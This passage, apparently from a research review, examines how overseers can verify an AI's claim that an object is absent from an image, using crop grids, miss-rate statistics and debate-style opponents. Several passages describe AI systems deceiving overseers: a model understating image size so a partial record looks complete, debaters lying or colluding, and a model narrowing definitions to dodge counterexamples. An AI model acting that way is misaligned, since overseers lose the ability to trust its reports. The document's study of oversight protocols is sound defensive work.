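When an absent object is wrongly labeled "yes", a model that correctly answers "no" is counted as missing it. Correcting the labels lowered the miss rate of InternVL2.5 26B from 6.5 to 1.0 percent and that of PaliGemma 3B from 22.7 to 13.3 percent. Some of the one in five objects that RelCheck appeared to miss on POPE may also be label errors. *SpecLook* (2026) reports the same effect for its method, which lets a model stop after one view of an image when its answer seems reliable. On POPE, 234 of the method's early answers were wrong according to the original labels, but 137 of those were right according to the corrected labels and another 41 were excluded as ambiguous.

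### Deleting what three detectors miss

Some systems treat a detector's empty list as proof that an object is absent. In *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model writes a caption and GPT-4o lists the objects named in it. Three detectors, Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and OWLv2, then search for each object. If all three fail to find it, GPT-4o removes it from the caption without access to the image.

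Using three detectors makes it less likely that an object is wrongly deleted, because all three would have to miss it. If each detector missed 20 percent of small objects and their misses were independent, all three would miss a small object only 0.8 percent of the time. But small objects are harder for every detector to find, so their misses probably coincide much more often. If they all missed the same objects, the rate would still be 20 percent, and adding more detectors of the same kind wouldn't help.

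Suppose the caption correctly mentions a ring on the kitchen counter, and the ring is 60 pixels wide in the 4000-pixel-wide photograph. If the detectors shrink the photograph to a width of 1000 pixels, the ring is 15 pixels wide, and all three may miss it. The pipeline would then delete a true statement about the kind of detail a high-resolution caption is meant to preserve. It can also add small objects that the first caption left out, but only if the detectors find them with enough confidence.

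An overseer who reads only the finished caption may mistake a deletion for a claim that there is no ring. The caption looks the same whether the first model never mentioned a ring or the detectors failed to confirm one. A safer pipeline would keep the ring in the caption, note that three detectors didn't find it, and prompt the first model for the ring's location. If the model gives a box, a second reader can check a full-resolution crop.

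## Searching the whole image and estimating what was missed

A claim that something is absent from an image is better supported when it comes with a record of the search. The record lists each part of the image that a second reader examined, the question the reader was asked about that part, and the reader's answer. It gives more support when the parts cover the whole image and the reader's miss rate is low.

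### Overlapping crops

Neighbouring crops should overlap by at least the length of the object. Suppose a program cuts the 4000 by 3000 photograph into crops 1,000 pixels on a side, and the overseer wants to rule out any knife up to 200 pixels long, such as a small one at the back of the counter. For a side of length L, crops of size c and an overlap of o, the number of crops needed is

(L − o) / (c − o), rounded up.

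The width needs 3800/800 = 4.75 crops, rounded up to 5, and the height needs 2800/800 = 3.5, rounded up to 4, for a total of 5 × 4 = 20 crops. They could start at x = 0, 800, 1600, 2400 and 3000, and at y = 0, 800, 1600 and 2000.

Any knife of that size appears whole in at least one crop of this grid. The last crop that starts at or before the knife's left end covers the knife from left to right. The next crop starts at most 800 pixels further right, so the knife begins less than 800 pixels into this crop and ends less than 1,000 pixels into it. If there is no next crop, this one reaches the right edge of the photograph. The same reasoning applies from top to bottom.

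A text-only overseer can check all this by arithmetic. The first crop must start at 0 and the last must end at the edge, neighbours must start no more than 800 pixels apart, and all 20 combinations must appear in the record. The overseer should get the photograph's size from the program that holds the photograph. If the model being checked understated the width as 3,400 pixels, a list without the last column of crops would look complete.

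Each additional crop adds a chance of a false alarm. If the reader wrongly reports a knife in 1 percent of crops that have none, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 such crops is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. A false alarm is easier to deal with than a miss because it comes with a location, so a region check can show that the supposed knife is, for example, a spoon.

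The knife in the edited photograph is 880 pixels long, so an overlap of 200 pixels doesn't guarantee that any crop shows all of it. Raising the overlap to 880 pixels would take 468 crops and make a false alarm almost certain. Adding six crops of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels that overlap by 1,000 takes less work. A reader may have to shrink these to half their width and height, but the knife would still be 440 pixels long.

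Searching crop by crop also prevents a reader from skipping parts of the picture, as people often do. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* (2025) cites estimates that radiologists examine only about half of a mammogram before deciding it shows no lesion. Between 24 and 36 percent of the lesions they miss are in areas they never searched. Most misses must therefore have other causes, and searching the whole image would not prevent them.

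### Searching for the wrong words

One such cause is a search phrase that the detector doesn't match to the object. Kielar and Chaudhari (2026), in *Visual Thinking*, built a system that uses SAM 3 to count objects that are hard to find. SAM 3 first searches for the user's phrase, in overlapping tiles if the objects are small. A vision-language model then reviews the results and proposes other short phrases for SAM 3 to try. Its instructions include the sentence "Spatial pixel coverage does not establish semantic search completeness", and it is told not to assume that an empty result means the objects are absent.

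Tiling helps more when the search phrase already works. On aerial photographs of car parks, SAM 3's count was off by an average of 9.50 cars when it searched the whole picture, and by 1.58 when it searched four tiles. The full system, which adds new phrases, only reduced this to 1.47. On pictures of green citrus fruit among green leaves, nine tiles reduced the average error only from 26.26 to 24.00, but the full system reduced it to 14.14. The full system also shows SAM 3 examples of fruit it has already found, so the new phrases may not account for all of that improvement. In one picture with 34 fruits, the system reported 25, so it missed at least nine even though the tiles covered every pixel.

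A search phrase can also miss everything it should match. When SAM 3 searched a picture of sweets for "finger food", it found nothing, but searches for "corn candy" and "triangular candy" found every piece. An overseer who saw only the first result could have accepted a false claim that the picture contained no finger food.

The phrases are text, so an overseer can read them in the record and suggest others, such as "blade" or "black handle". But broader phrases also match the wrong objects. "Spiky fruit" added dragon fruit to one of the system's counts, and "textured oval fruit" marked every fruit in the picture. A search for "metal object" would probably find the kettle and all the spoons as well as most knives. The system can stop once it has tried at least three new phrases and the last has found nothing new. This limits the work, but another phrase could still find more.

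The record also has to show that the model searched every crop. When Kielar and Chaudhari asked Claude Opus 5.5 to count objects in crowded pictures, it often counted a few patches and extrapolated. Its estimates were off by 10.50 objects on average, and its lists of located objects were off by 30.07. Extrapolation works for counting hundreds of similar objects, but it can't rule out a single knife in a patch the model never examined.

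### From a miss rate to a probability

Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what a complete search is worth. Let p be the probability of a knife before the search, m the miss rate, and f the false-alarm rate of the whole search. Then

P(knife | not found) = p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f)).

Suppose 10 percent of photographs like this one contain a knife, the search misses 10 percent of knives, and 5 percent of photographs without a knife still produce a false alarm after region checks. Out of 1,000 photographs, 100 contain a knife, and the search misses 10 of them. It correctly finds nothing in 855 of the other 900, so it returns "not found" 865 times, and 10 of those answers are wrong. A "not found" answer therefore lowers the probability of a knife from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent.

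The false-alarm rate hardly affects this result. If it were 18 percent instead of 5, "not found" would leave a 1.3 percent probability that a knife is there. The miss rate matters much more. If the only knife likely to be on this counter is one half under a tea towel, and the search misses 70 percent of such knives, the remaining probability is about 7.6 percent. The starting probability matters too. If an overseer starts at 50 percent and a search that misses one knife in ten finds nothing, the probability is still 9.5 percent.

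### Searching a second time

A second search can reduce the probability tenfold or not at all, depending on how often it misses the knives that the first search missed. That rate can differ greatly from its miss rate on knives in general. In the table, the starting probability is 10 percent and each search has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Searches that found nothing | Share of knives missed by all of them | Probability of a knife afterwards |
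|---|---|---|
| One search | 10% | 1.2% |
| Two searches with independent errors | 1% | 0.12% |
| Two searches, where the second misses 60% of the knives the first missed | 6% | 0.73% |
| Two searches that make the same errors | 10% | 1.2% |

Running the same detector again on the same crops normally belongs in the last row, because it returns the same boxes. Using a different model, a different phrase or a shifted grid of crops is more likely to produce different errors.

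Even two unrelated models will tend to miss the same knives, just as different detectors probably miss the same small objects. Suppose 80 of 100 knives are in plain view and each search misses 10 percent of them, while the other 20 are half hidden and each search misses 70 percent of those. The first search misses 8 visible knives and 14 hidden ones, or 22 in all. If the second search's chance of missing each knife doesn't depend on the first result, both searches miss an average of 0.8 visible knives and 9.8 hidden ones. That is 10.6 percent of the knives, more than twice the 4.8 percent an overseer would get by multiplying 22 percent by itself.

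Experiments with people have found both patterns. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. When a display contained two unlike targets, people missed the same target both times in 12.8 percent of displays, compared with 6.8 percent expected by chance. When the two targets were alike, double misses were about as common as chance predicted. In *Error-prone states in visual search*, Wolfe and Choi (2025) describe searches for a T among Ls, in which people miss 5 to 10 percent of targets, but missing one tends not to change the chance of missing it again in the same display. A second look should help more in these searches.

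An overseer can measure the overlap by running both searches on images known to contain a knife and counting how many knives both miss. Until then, it shouldn't multiply the two miss rates.

### Testing on images that contain the object

To measure a miss rate, run the same search on a set of images known to contain a knife and count the failures. If the search misses the knife in 30 of 300 images, its miss rate is probably between 7 and 14 percent. If it misses none, the miss rate may still be above zero. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n after n independent trials with no failures, or about 1 percent for 300 images.

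The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded. A search with miss rate m finds all n knives with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, and the limit is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5 percent. For small m, that value is about −ln(0.05)/n. A search that misses 1 percent of knives would get through 300 images without a miss only about 5 percent of the time. A single miss in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

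Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask first how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects, because a careless trial can also find none. It would be a similar mistake to run 300 ordinary searches, learn of no misses, and conclude that the miss rate is below 1 percent, because nobody would notice a miss without knowing which photographs contain knives.

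Too few trials can make an absence claim look much stronger than it is. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* (2026) screened for RNA features that appear in liver cancer but not in normal tissue. When the researchers applied the rule of three to their normal samples, the number of candidates whose absence from normal tissue was supported fell from 981 to 8 under one criterion. Finding the knives in all 30 test images that contain them would still allow a miss rate of nearly 10 percent.

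The limit applies only to images and objects like those in the test. If only 20 of the 300 photographs show a half-hidden knife, the search could find all 20 and still miss about 14 percent of such knives elsewhere. The overseer should therefore test on photographs whose rooms, lighting, object sizes and degrees of concealment are similar to those the claim covers, using the same crops, phrases and thresholds as the actual search.

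Tests also tend to be easier than real cases. A photograph usually enters a test set because an annotator saw the knife in it, so the set leaves out knives that annotators overlook. Pasting knives into photographs avoids this problem, but a pasted knife may have unnatural edges or lighting that make it easier to detect. The measured miss rate is then too low, and the overseer may not be able to tell by how much.

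### Why rare objects are easier to miss

For human searchers, the miss rate also depends on how often the object appears. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later studies that found the same effect with baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards.

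A miss rate measured where knives are common can therefore make an absence claim look too strong where they are rare. Suppose 1 percent of images contain a knife and the searcher has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If the miss rate is 7 percent, an image in which the searcher finds no knife still has a 0.07 percent chance of containing one. If the miss rate is 30 percent, that chance is 0.3 percent. Both chances are small because few images contain knives, but a searcher with the higher miss rate would still miss nearly a third of the knives present.

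The effect can be even larger for extremely rare objects. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science) reports on players who had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during ordinary work than in that session.

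Not every study has found the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices missed rare targets no more often than common ones, possibly because the task was easy. The cause is also uncertain. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each complete 1,420 searches for a T among Ls, and followed a quarter of the searches with a question about whether their minds had wandered. People missed targets more often when only 10 percent of displays had one than when half did, and mind wandering explained most of the difference in most of the analyses. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity probably has some direct effect.

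If boredom is the main cause, a program that examines each crop separately may not have this problem. But a vision-language model may miss an unlikely object for other reasons, such as relying on which objects usually appear in a bathroom or a kitchen. A model that has answered "no" to 19 crops in one conversation might also be more likely to answer "no" to the twentieth. The overseer can avoid this last risk by having the program submit each crop in a new conversation.

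The method of Evans and colleagues is a good way to test either kind of searcher. An overseer can mix 300 knife photographs into ordinary requests at a low rate instead of submitting them in one batch. The overseer then measures the miss rate under the same conditions in which they will use it.

The effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to respond more slowly. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

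### Searching a robot's recordings

A robot that has explored an apartment can search its stored pictures for an object before going to fetch it. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) tests how well such a search detects that an object is absent. In one version, a model captions every picture in advance. When the robot receives a request, a text search picks the five pictures whose captions fit it best, and SAM 3 looks for the object in each. If SAM 3 doesn't find it in any of them, the robot answers "not found".

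The researchers used recordings of eight apartments, with 100 to 1,000 pictures each, and made 100 requests per apartment. The requested object was present for about 70 percent of the requests. In the table, specificity is the percentage of absent objects that the system reported as absent, and recall is the percentage of present objects that it located correctly.

| Search method | Specificity | Recall |
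|---|---|---|
| Five pictures chosen by caption, judged by a language model from captions alone | 8.5 | 76.8 |
| Five pictures chosen by caption, checked by SAM 3 | 92.5 | 63.8 |
| Every picture, checked by SAM 3 | 67.6 | 72.5 |

The language model worked from text alone and almost always chose a picture. Paul and colleagues had allowed it to infer objects that the captions didn't mention. For example, it might infer dish soap from captions that described a sink and a bottle of cleaner.

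Searching every picture found more objects but also gave more false alarms, as the arithmetic for crops predicts. With hundreds of pictures per apartment, a false-alarm rate well below 1 percent per picture is enough to lower specificity to 67.6 percent. Checking only five pictures avoids most false alarms, but then "not found" depends on the captions and could mean that the object was in a picture that wasn't checked.

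Recall was 63.8 percent. The other 36.2 percent of requests for objects that were present include those for which the system chose the wrong picture and those it wrongly answered with "not found". Because 93.6 percent of the pictures it chose were correct, wrong pictures can account for only a few of these failures, and the rate of false "not found" answers must have been between about 32 and 36 percent. Most of the requested objects were present, so well over 40 percent of all "not found" answers were wrong, even though the specificity was 92.5 percent. If only 10 percent of the requested objects had been present, about 4 percent of the "not found" answers would have been wrong.

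Paul and colleagues then tried the methods on about 450 pictures from a real robot on a university campus. With captions and SAM 3, the system located 18 of 21 present objects and gave one false alarm in 15 requests for absent ones. The published specificity is 94.1 percent, but 14 out of 15 is 93.3 percent, so they may have counted slightly differently. The difference hardly matters with so few requests, because even zero false alarms in 15 would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 18 percent.

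The robot's camera was about a metre above the floor, at countertop height. An object under a table or on top of a cupboard might not appear in any picture, so even a perfect search of the recordings would not show that it was absent from the building.

### Whether the record is complete

A search record supports an absence claim only if nothing relevant is missing from it. Wu and colleagues require a verifier of automated actions to have information on how the system collected records, how long it kept them, and whether the search covered all of them before concluding that a record doesn't exist. The verifier doesn't need this information if it has found a suitable record. Their examples are constructed, so they illustrate these conditions but don't show how often real systems meet them.

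Images make part of this easier, because the photograph's size and the overlap rule determine all 20 crops in advance. The overseer should list those crops itself and compare the list with the answers it received. If it made the list from the answers, a crop that failed to load would be missing from both, and the record would seem complete.

An overseer can include a missing crop in the miss rate. Suppose 5 percent of knives would be visible only in the missing crop, and the search misses 10 percent of the others. The overall miss rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5 percent, and the probability that a knife is present after a "not found" result is 1.7 percent instead of 1.2. This only works if the overseer knows the crop is missing. The estimate is also too low if someone left the crop out because it contained the knife.

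Wu and colleagues also require a definite verdict on every candidate. A single record that might qualify but that nobody has been able to assess prevents the conclusion that no such record exists. Similarly, if the reader answers "no knife" for 19 crops and "unsure" for one, the overseer should leave the claim undecided until the reader can give a definite answer from a sharper or wider crop.

The record must also show that the search took place as described. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Memory*, study logs of AI agents that share information. If an agent should have cancelled an order and the log shows no cancellation, the agent may have failed to act, or the system may not have recorded the channel it used. They examined 398 pairs of runs in which one agent had met its duty and the other hadn't. Removing one kind of evidence, such as whether an agent had received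 a message, made the logs identical in 82.4 percent of the pairs, so no judge could have used those logs to tell the two runs apart.

A log that contains only "20 crops searched, no knife found" has the same weakness, because it would look the same whether the reader received 20 sharp crops, 20 blurred ones or 20 copies of one crop. For each crop, the program that holds the photograph should therefore record the coordinates, the size in pixels as the reader received it, the exact question and the full answer. It can also record a checksum, a short code computed from the crop's pixels, so that anyone with the photograph can later confirm which crops the reader received.

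## Letting an opponent point to a counterexample

If a model claims that a photograph contains no knife, it cannot prove this by pointing, but anyone who finds a knife can refute the claim by pointing to it. An overseer can therefore give the photograph to an opponent, a second model rewarded for finding something that refutes the first model's claim. The opponent marks a region, and a second reader inspects only that region.

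"There is no knife" means no possible box on the picture would contain one. The grid from 0 to 1000 allows about 250 billion boxes, far too many to inspect. An opponent can point to the box that seems most likely to refute the claim, so the overseer only has to check that one.

This is a short version of debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems argue before a judge, who picks the winner. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say experiments have to establish for each setting. This is plausible when the lie is that something is absent, because one box around a counterexample is enough to refute it.

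### The protocol on the kitchen photograph

The protocol has six steps:

1. The overseer defines "knife" and gives both models the definition.
2. The first model claims that no part of the picture shows a knife.
3. The opponent examines the photograph and returns either a box or "none found".
4. A program checks the coordinates and cuts the crop from the original photograph.
5. The second reader receives only the crop and the question "What is this object?"
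6. The overseer compares the answer with the definition and rewards the opponent if the object is a knife.

In the edited photograph, the opponent might return the box [200,760,420,790], which covers less than 1 percent of the picture. If the reader answers "a kitchen knife", the overseer rejects the first model's claim. In the original photograph, the opponent might mark the long spoon beside the sink, and the reader would answer "a spoon".

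The table gives the four possible outcomes, assuming that the reader is right and that, if there is a knife, a box is on it.

| In the picture | Opponent's answer | Reader's report | What the overseer may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knife | A box | "A knife" | The claim is false |
| A knife | "None found" | None | The claim is more likely than before, although it is false |
| No knife | A box | "A spoon" | This box doesn't refute the claim, but a knife could be elsewhere |
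| No knife | "None found" | None | The claim is more likely than before |

The opponent may miss a counterexample that exists. Suppose the first model labels 1,000 photographs "no knife", but 100 of them contain one. The opponent finds the knife in 80 of those, and the reader confirms all 80. The reader also wrongly confirms a box in 18 of the 900 photographs without a knife. Of the 98 photographs with a confirmed box, 80 (about 82 percent) contain a knife. Of the 902 without a confirmed box, 20 (about 2.2 percent) contain a knife.

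When the reader confirms that a box contains a knife, that result is only as reliable as the reader's ability to reject lookalikes. If the opponent points to nothing, how much that tells the overseer depends on how well the opponent can find knives. The reader's mistakes are easier to fix, because the overseer can have a person look at 98 crops.

### "No sixth mug"

An opponent can also challenge "exactly five mugs" by marking a sixth. The overseer then has to check that the first model hasn't already counted that mug. If the opponent's box is [300,560,385,680], it contains the listed point (330,620), so the two models may have marked the same mug, or two mugs with one partly behind the other. The reader can settle this the same way as for two points that are close together.

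Suppose the opponent instead marks a mug mostly hidden behind the toaster, at [905,480,940,550]. No listed point falls in that box. If the reader sees a mug there, "exactly five" is false and the overseer can record "at least six". It can't record "exactly six" until the opponent has had a chance to find a seventh.

For large counts, the opponent may not know which object the first model missed. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some limit, and the same method works for counting cars in an aerial photograph of a car park. Suppose the first model counts 212 cars, without listing them, and the opponent counts 213. The first model must state how many cars are in each half of the picture, and the opponent names a half where it disagrees. They then divide that half in the same way. If the cars are spread fairly evenly, about eight divisions leave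 a region with one or two cars. The overseer only has to count those and check that the two halves add up to the previous total each time. The models also need a rule for cars on a dividing line, such as counting each car where its centre is.

### When the opponent's silence counts

Irving and colleagues built a website for a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal only one pixel per debate. If Alice claims a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. Irving and colleagues therefore treat his decision not to reveal it as an admission that Alice is right.

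That inference works because Bob can see the pixel, wins by exposing a lie and has no reason to protect Alice. An opponent's silence about a knife is evidence that there is no knife only under similar conditions. Even then it is weaker evidence, because the opponent has to search the whole counter, while Bob has been told which pixel to check.

The opponent must first be able to find such objects. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) gives a formula for how much an adversary's strength matters in a related setting. A classifier sees only a piece of each image. A helper called Merlin chooses pieces that lead it to the right answer, and an adversary called Morgana chooses pieces that mislead it. Let εc be the classifier's highest error rate with Merlin for either class, and εs its highest error rate with Morgana. The precision of Merlin's pieces, roughly how reliably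 they indicate the right class, is then at least

1 − εc − (κεs/α) / (1 − εc + κεs/(αB)).

Here α measures Morgana's success relative to Merlin's, κ depends on how features are distributed across the images, and B is the imbalance between the classes. If κ and B are 1 and both error rates are 5 percent, the guarantee is 90 percent when α is 1 but only about 60 percent when α is 0.1, so resisting a weak adversary is much weaker evidence. In the kitchen example, the overseer can measure the opponent's strength on photographs known to contain knives, especially those where the first model missed them.

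The opponent must also gain by reporting what it finds. Suppose it earns 1 point for a confirmed box, loses c points for a rejected one and gets nothing for silence. If it estimates a probability q that the reader will confirm a box, its expected score for offering that box is q − c(1 − q), so it should do so when q is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, it would not report an object with a 40 percent chance of being confirmed. With c = 0.1, it would report anything above about 9 percent. A low penalty is better for the overseer because a rejected box uses up only one region check.

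Even with a good reward, an opponent may stop looking for counterexamples if the first model is almost always right. Irving and colleagues describe a similar cycle in training, in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies, so one can start lying again and win. Mixing in "no knife" claims about photographs that contain knives would keep giving the opponent something to find.

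Finally, the opponent must not share the first model's blind spots or interests. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both debaters so that they are equally strong. But an identical copy will probably miss the same knives in a photograph, so a different model is a better choice. Even different models can share a weakness. Most of the ten models that Guo and colleagues tested often reported erased parts as present, so they might all accept "the toaster has no missing parts".

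An opponent that sees the knife may still not point to it if it shares the first model's interests. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but the judge has no independent measure of honesty, so the two could collude on lies that sound consistent. Likewise, if a firm rewards both models for clearing photographs quickly, the opponent gains by staying silent.

### Filtering false counterexamples

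An opponent with no penalty for rejected boxes will always mark something. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, trained two networks, a prover and a verifier, on a similar game. The prover always tried to convince the verifier that a picture contained a blue plus sign. When there was one, the prover learned to send its coordinates. When there was none, it sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier learned to reject it. Verifiers trained with provers that only cooperated were easy to deceive. An overseer should therefore test its reader on the most knife-like objects an opponent can find, rather than on random pieces of counter, which would be too easy.

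Some current models would make poor readers. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) tested models that zoom in on a photograph while answering a question, and replaced each model's first crop with one that either showed the target or didn't. Pixel Reasoner reported the target in 56.9 percent of the crops without it. DeepEyes did so in 98.8 percent, so as a reader it would confirm almost any box. CodeV made this error in only 0.7 percent, but it reported no target in 87.9 percent of the crops that contained one, so it would reject most real knives. The study's own model, FaithTWI, was right about 94.5 percent of the crops.

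These models had asked for the crop themselves and probably expected to see the target. A separate reader given a neutral question may do better. When the test used crops the models had chosen, Pixel Reasoner's rate of false claims on crops without the target rose to 91.9 percent. Those crops may have contained more lookalikes, and an opponent would also mark lookalikes.

An opponent could also mislead the reader by drawing a tight box around the spoon's handle, so that the crop shows only a strip of metal. The program can reduce this risk by adding a margin. The first model can also respond with a wider box that includes the bowl, which gives the reader a visible feature to identify.

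The opponent should be allowed more than one box. In a live test by Paul and colleagues, a robot searched its recordings for a chair painted red, white and blue. The right picture ranked third, and SAM 3 confirmed it after rejecting the first two. An opponent limited to its first choice would have missed that counterexample. But more boxes, like more crops, increase the chance of a false confirmation.

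### Is a letter opener a knife?

Suppose the opponent marks a letter opener lying on an envelope, and the reader correctly describes it as "a thin metal blade with a blunt edge". The overseer still doesn't know whether the claim is false, because the dispute is about what "knife" means, which a closer look at the crop can't settle.

What counts as a knife depends on what the claim is for. If a parent wants to know whether the kitchen is safe for a toddler, the definition should include anything with a blade or a sharp point. For someone laying the table, only cutlery matters. The overseer should choose the definition before the search, because otherwise the first model could reject each counterexample by narrowing the meaning of "knife".

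No definition will anticipate every object. If an unexpected one turns up, the overseer can record a narrower claim, such as "no knife, apart from a possible one at [610,880,700,900]", and let the opponent continue searching. The overseer should also give the opponent a small reward for useful borderline cases. Without that reward, an opponent that loses points for rejected boxes might not mention the letter opener.

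### Debates about handwritten digits

The first experiment by Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw a digit that the judge couldn't see. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel that wasn't black. They couldn't lie about a pixel's value, but the dishonest debater could choose pixels that made the digit look like another.

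The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognize digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. A search program played both debaters. It tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could query the judge as it searched. The table gives the percentage of digits the judge got right.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its answer | Debate, liar commits to an answer |
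|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Part of the gain in the last column comes from the judge's easier choice between the two stated digits instead of all ten. But the program tried all nine wrong digits for each picture, and the liar won if any of them succeeded. The benefit of commitment is another reason to fix the definition of "knife" in advance.

Successful lies mostly claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest that this happened because the debaters couldn't reveal black pixels. An honest debater could have ruled out an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. Like the crop of the open jar, that pixel would show that something is absent from the one place it would have to be.

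### Debates before a judge who can't see the image

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, tested written debates between models that could see an image. Four open vision-language models of about 7 billion parameters answered questions from three benchmarks: MME, MMMU (college-level questions) and MathVista (mathematics with pictures). Whenever two models disagreed, each defended its answer for two rounds. The judge, a text-only language model with 32 billion parameters, read their arguments and each model's description of the image.

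For comparison, each model also acted as a single adviser, defending its answer while the judge asked questions. Researchers call this consultancy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the disputed questions.

| Model | Alone | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo 7B-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
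| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |

Debate beat a single adviser by 12.8 points for the weakest model but only 0.6 for the strongest. When advising alone, three of the four models convinced the judge much more often than they were right. In debates, how often they convinced the judge was closer to how often they were right. But accuracy fell when one model was far better than the other, as with Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo 7B-O on MME.

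Even with debate, the judge was wrong on about 40 percent of the disputed questions. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model can use a false description to mislead the judge, who has no visual evidence to check it against. They suggest giving the judge partial access to the image, which a box and a second reader would provide.

In one of their published debates, the models disagreed about whether New Jersey or Georgia was darker on a map of hospital beds. In the second round, each reversed its own description of the colours, so a judge who had only the text couldn't tell which state was darker. Two crops shown side by side could have settled it. In another case, the judge could decide whether a tandem bicycle counts as a car without seeing the image because, as with the letter opener, the question was about what a word means.

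### Later studies of debate

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) had earlier compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, one of which used images from MMMU. In that task, the judge could see the image, and the judge and debaters were all Gemini 1.5 Pro. Consultancy, in which the adviser was assigned the wrong answer half the time, did significantly worse than debate. But debate did not differ significantly from letting the judge answer alone (p = 0.11).

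Debate helped more when the judge lacked information. On tasks where only the debaters could read an article, most judges did better with debate than on their own. A tool confirmed that the debaters' quotations came from the article, much as a program can ensure a crop is authentic by cutting it from the original photograph. An overseer who can't see the image is in a similar position to those judges, so the article results are probably a better guide than the image results.

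When Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose its answer, it chose correctly on 71 percent of the image questions. Across the tasks, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice when another model argued against it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a format closer to the knife protocol, though on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In one pair where verdicts didn't improve, the judge checked the solution itself in 67 to 82 percent of reviewed cases without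 a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. An overseer should likewise have someone inspect the opponent's box before accepting it.

The first critique provided nearly all the benefit. Critics tended to approve wrong solutions more often than they invented flaws in correct ones. If opponents behave the same way with pictures, their failure to object will be less reliable than their boxes. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

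Other results also suggest that the choice of judge matters. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85 to 90.40 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26 to 78.95 percent, although that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raised judge accuracy by 12.9 percent on average by having models work together to reduce a disagreement to simple points the judge could check, and a disputed box is already such a point.

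None of these studies reports separate results for absence claims. The benchmarks contain some, such as an MMMU question about what a painting does not show, but the scores combine them with other questions. Results for absence claims could well be different, because in a dispute about whether an image shows a knife, only the side that says it does has anything to point to.

A direct test would have overseers judge true and false claims of absence with help from a single adviser, a debate in words, or an opponent who can mark boxes. It would measure how many false claims the overseers caught with each method and how many true claims they wrongly rejected. Some of the false claims should involve objects that the first model tends to miss, to test whether the opponent misses them too.
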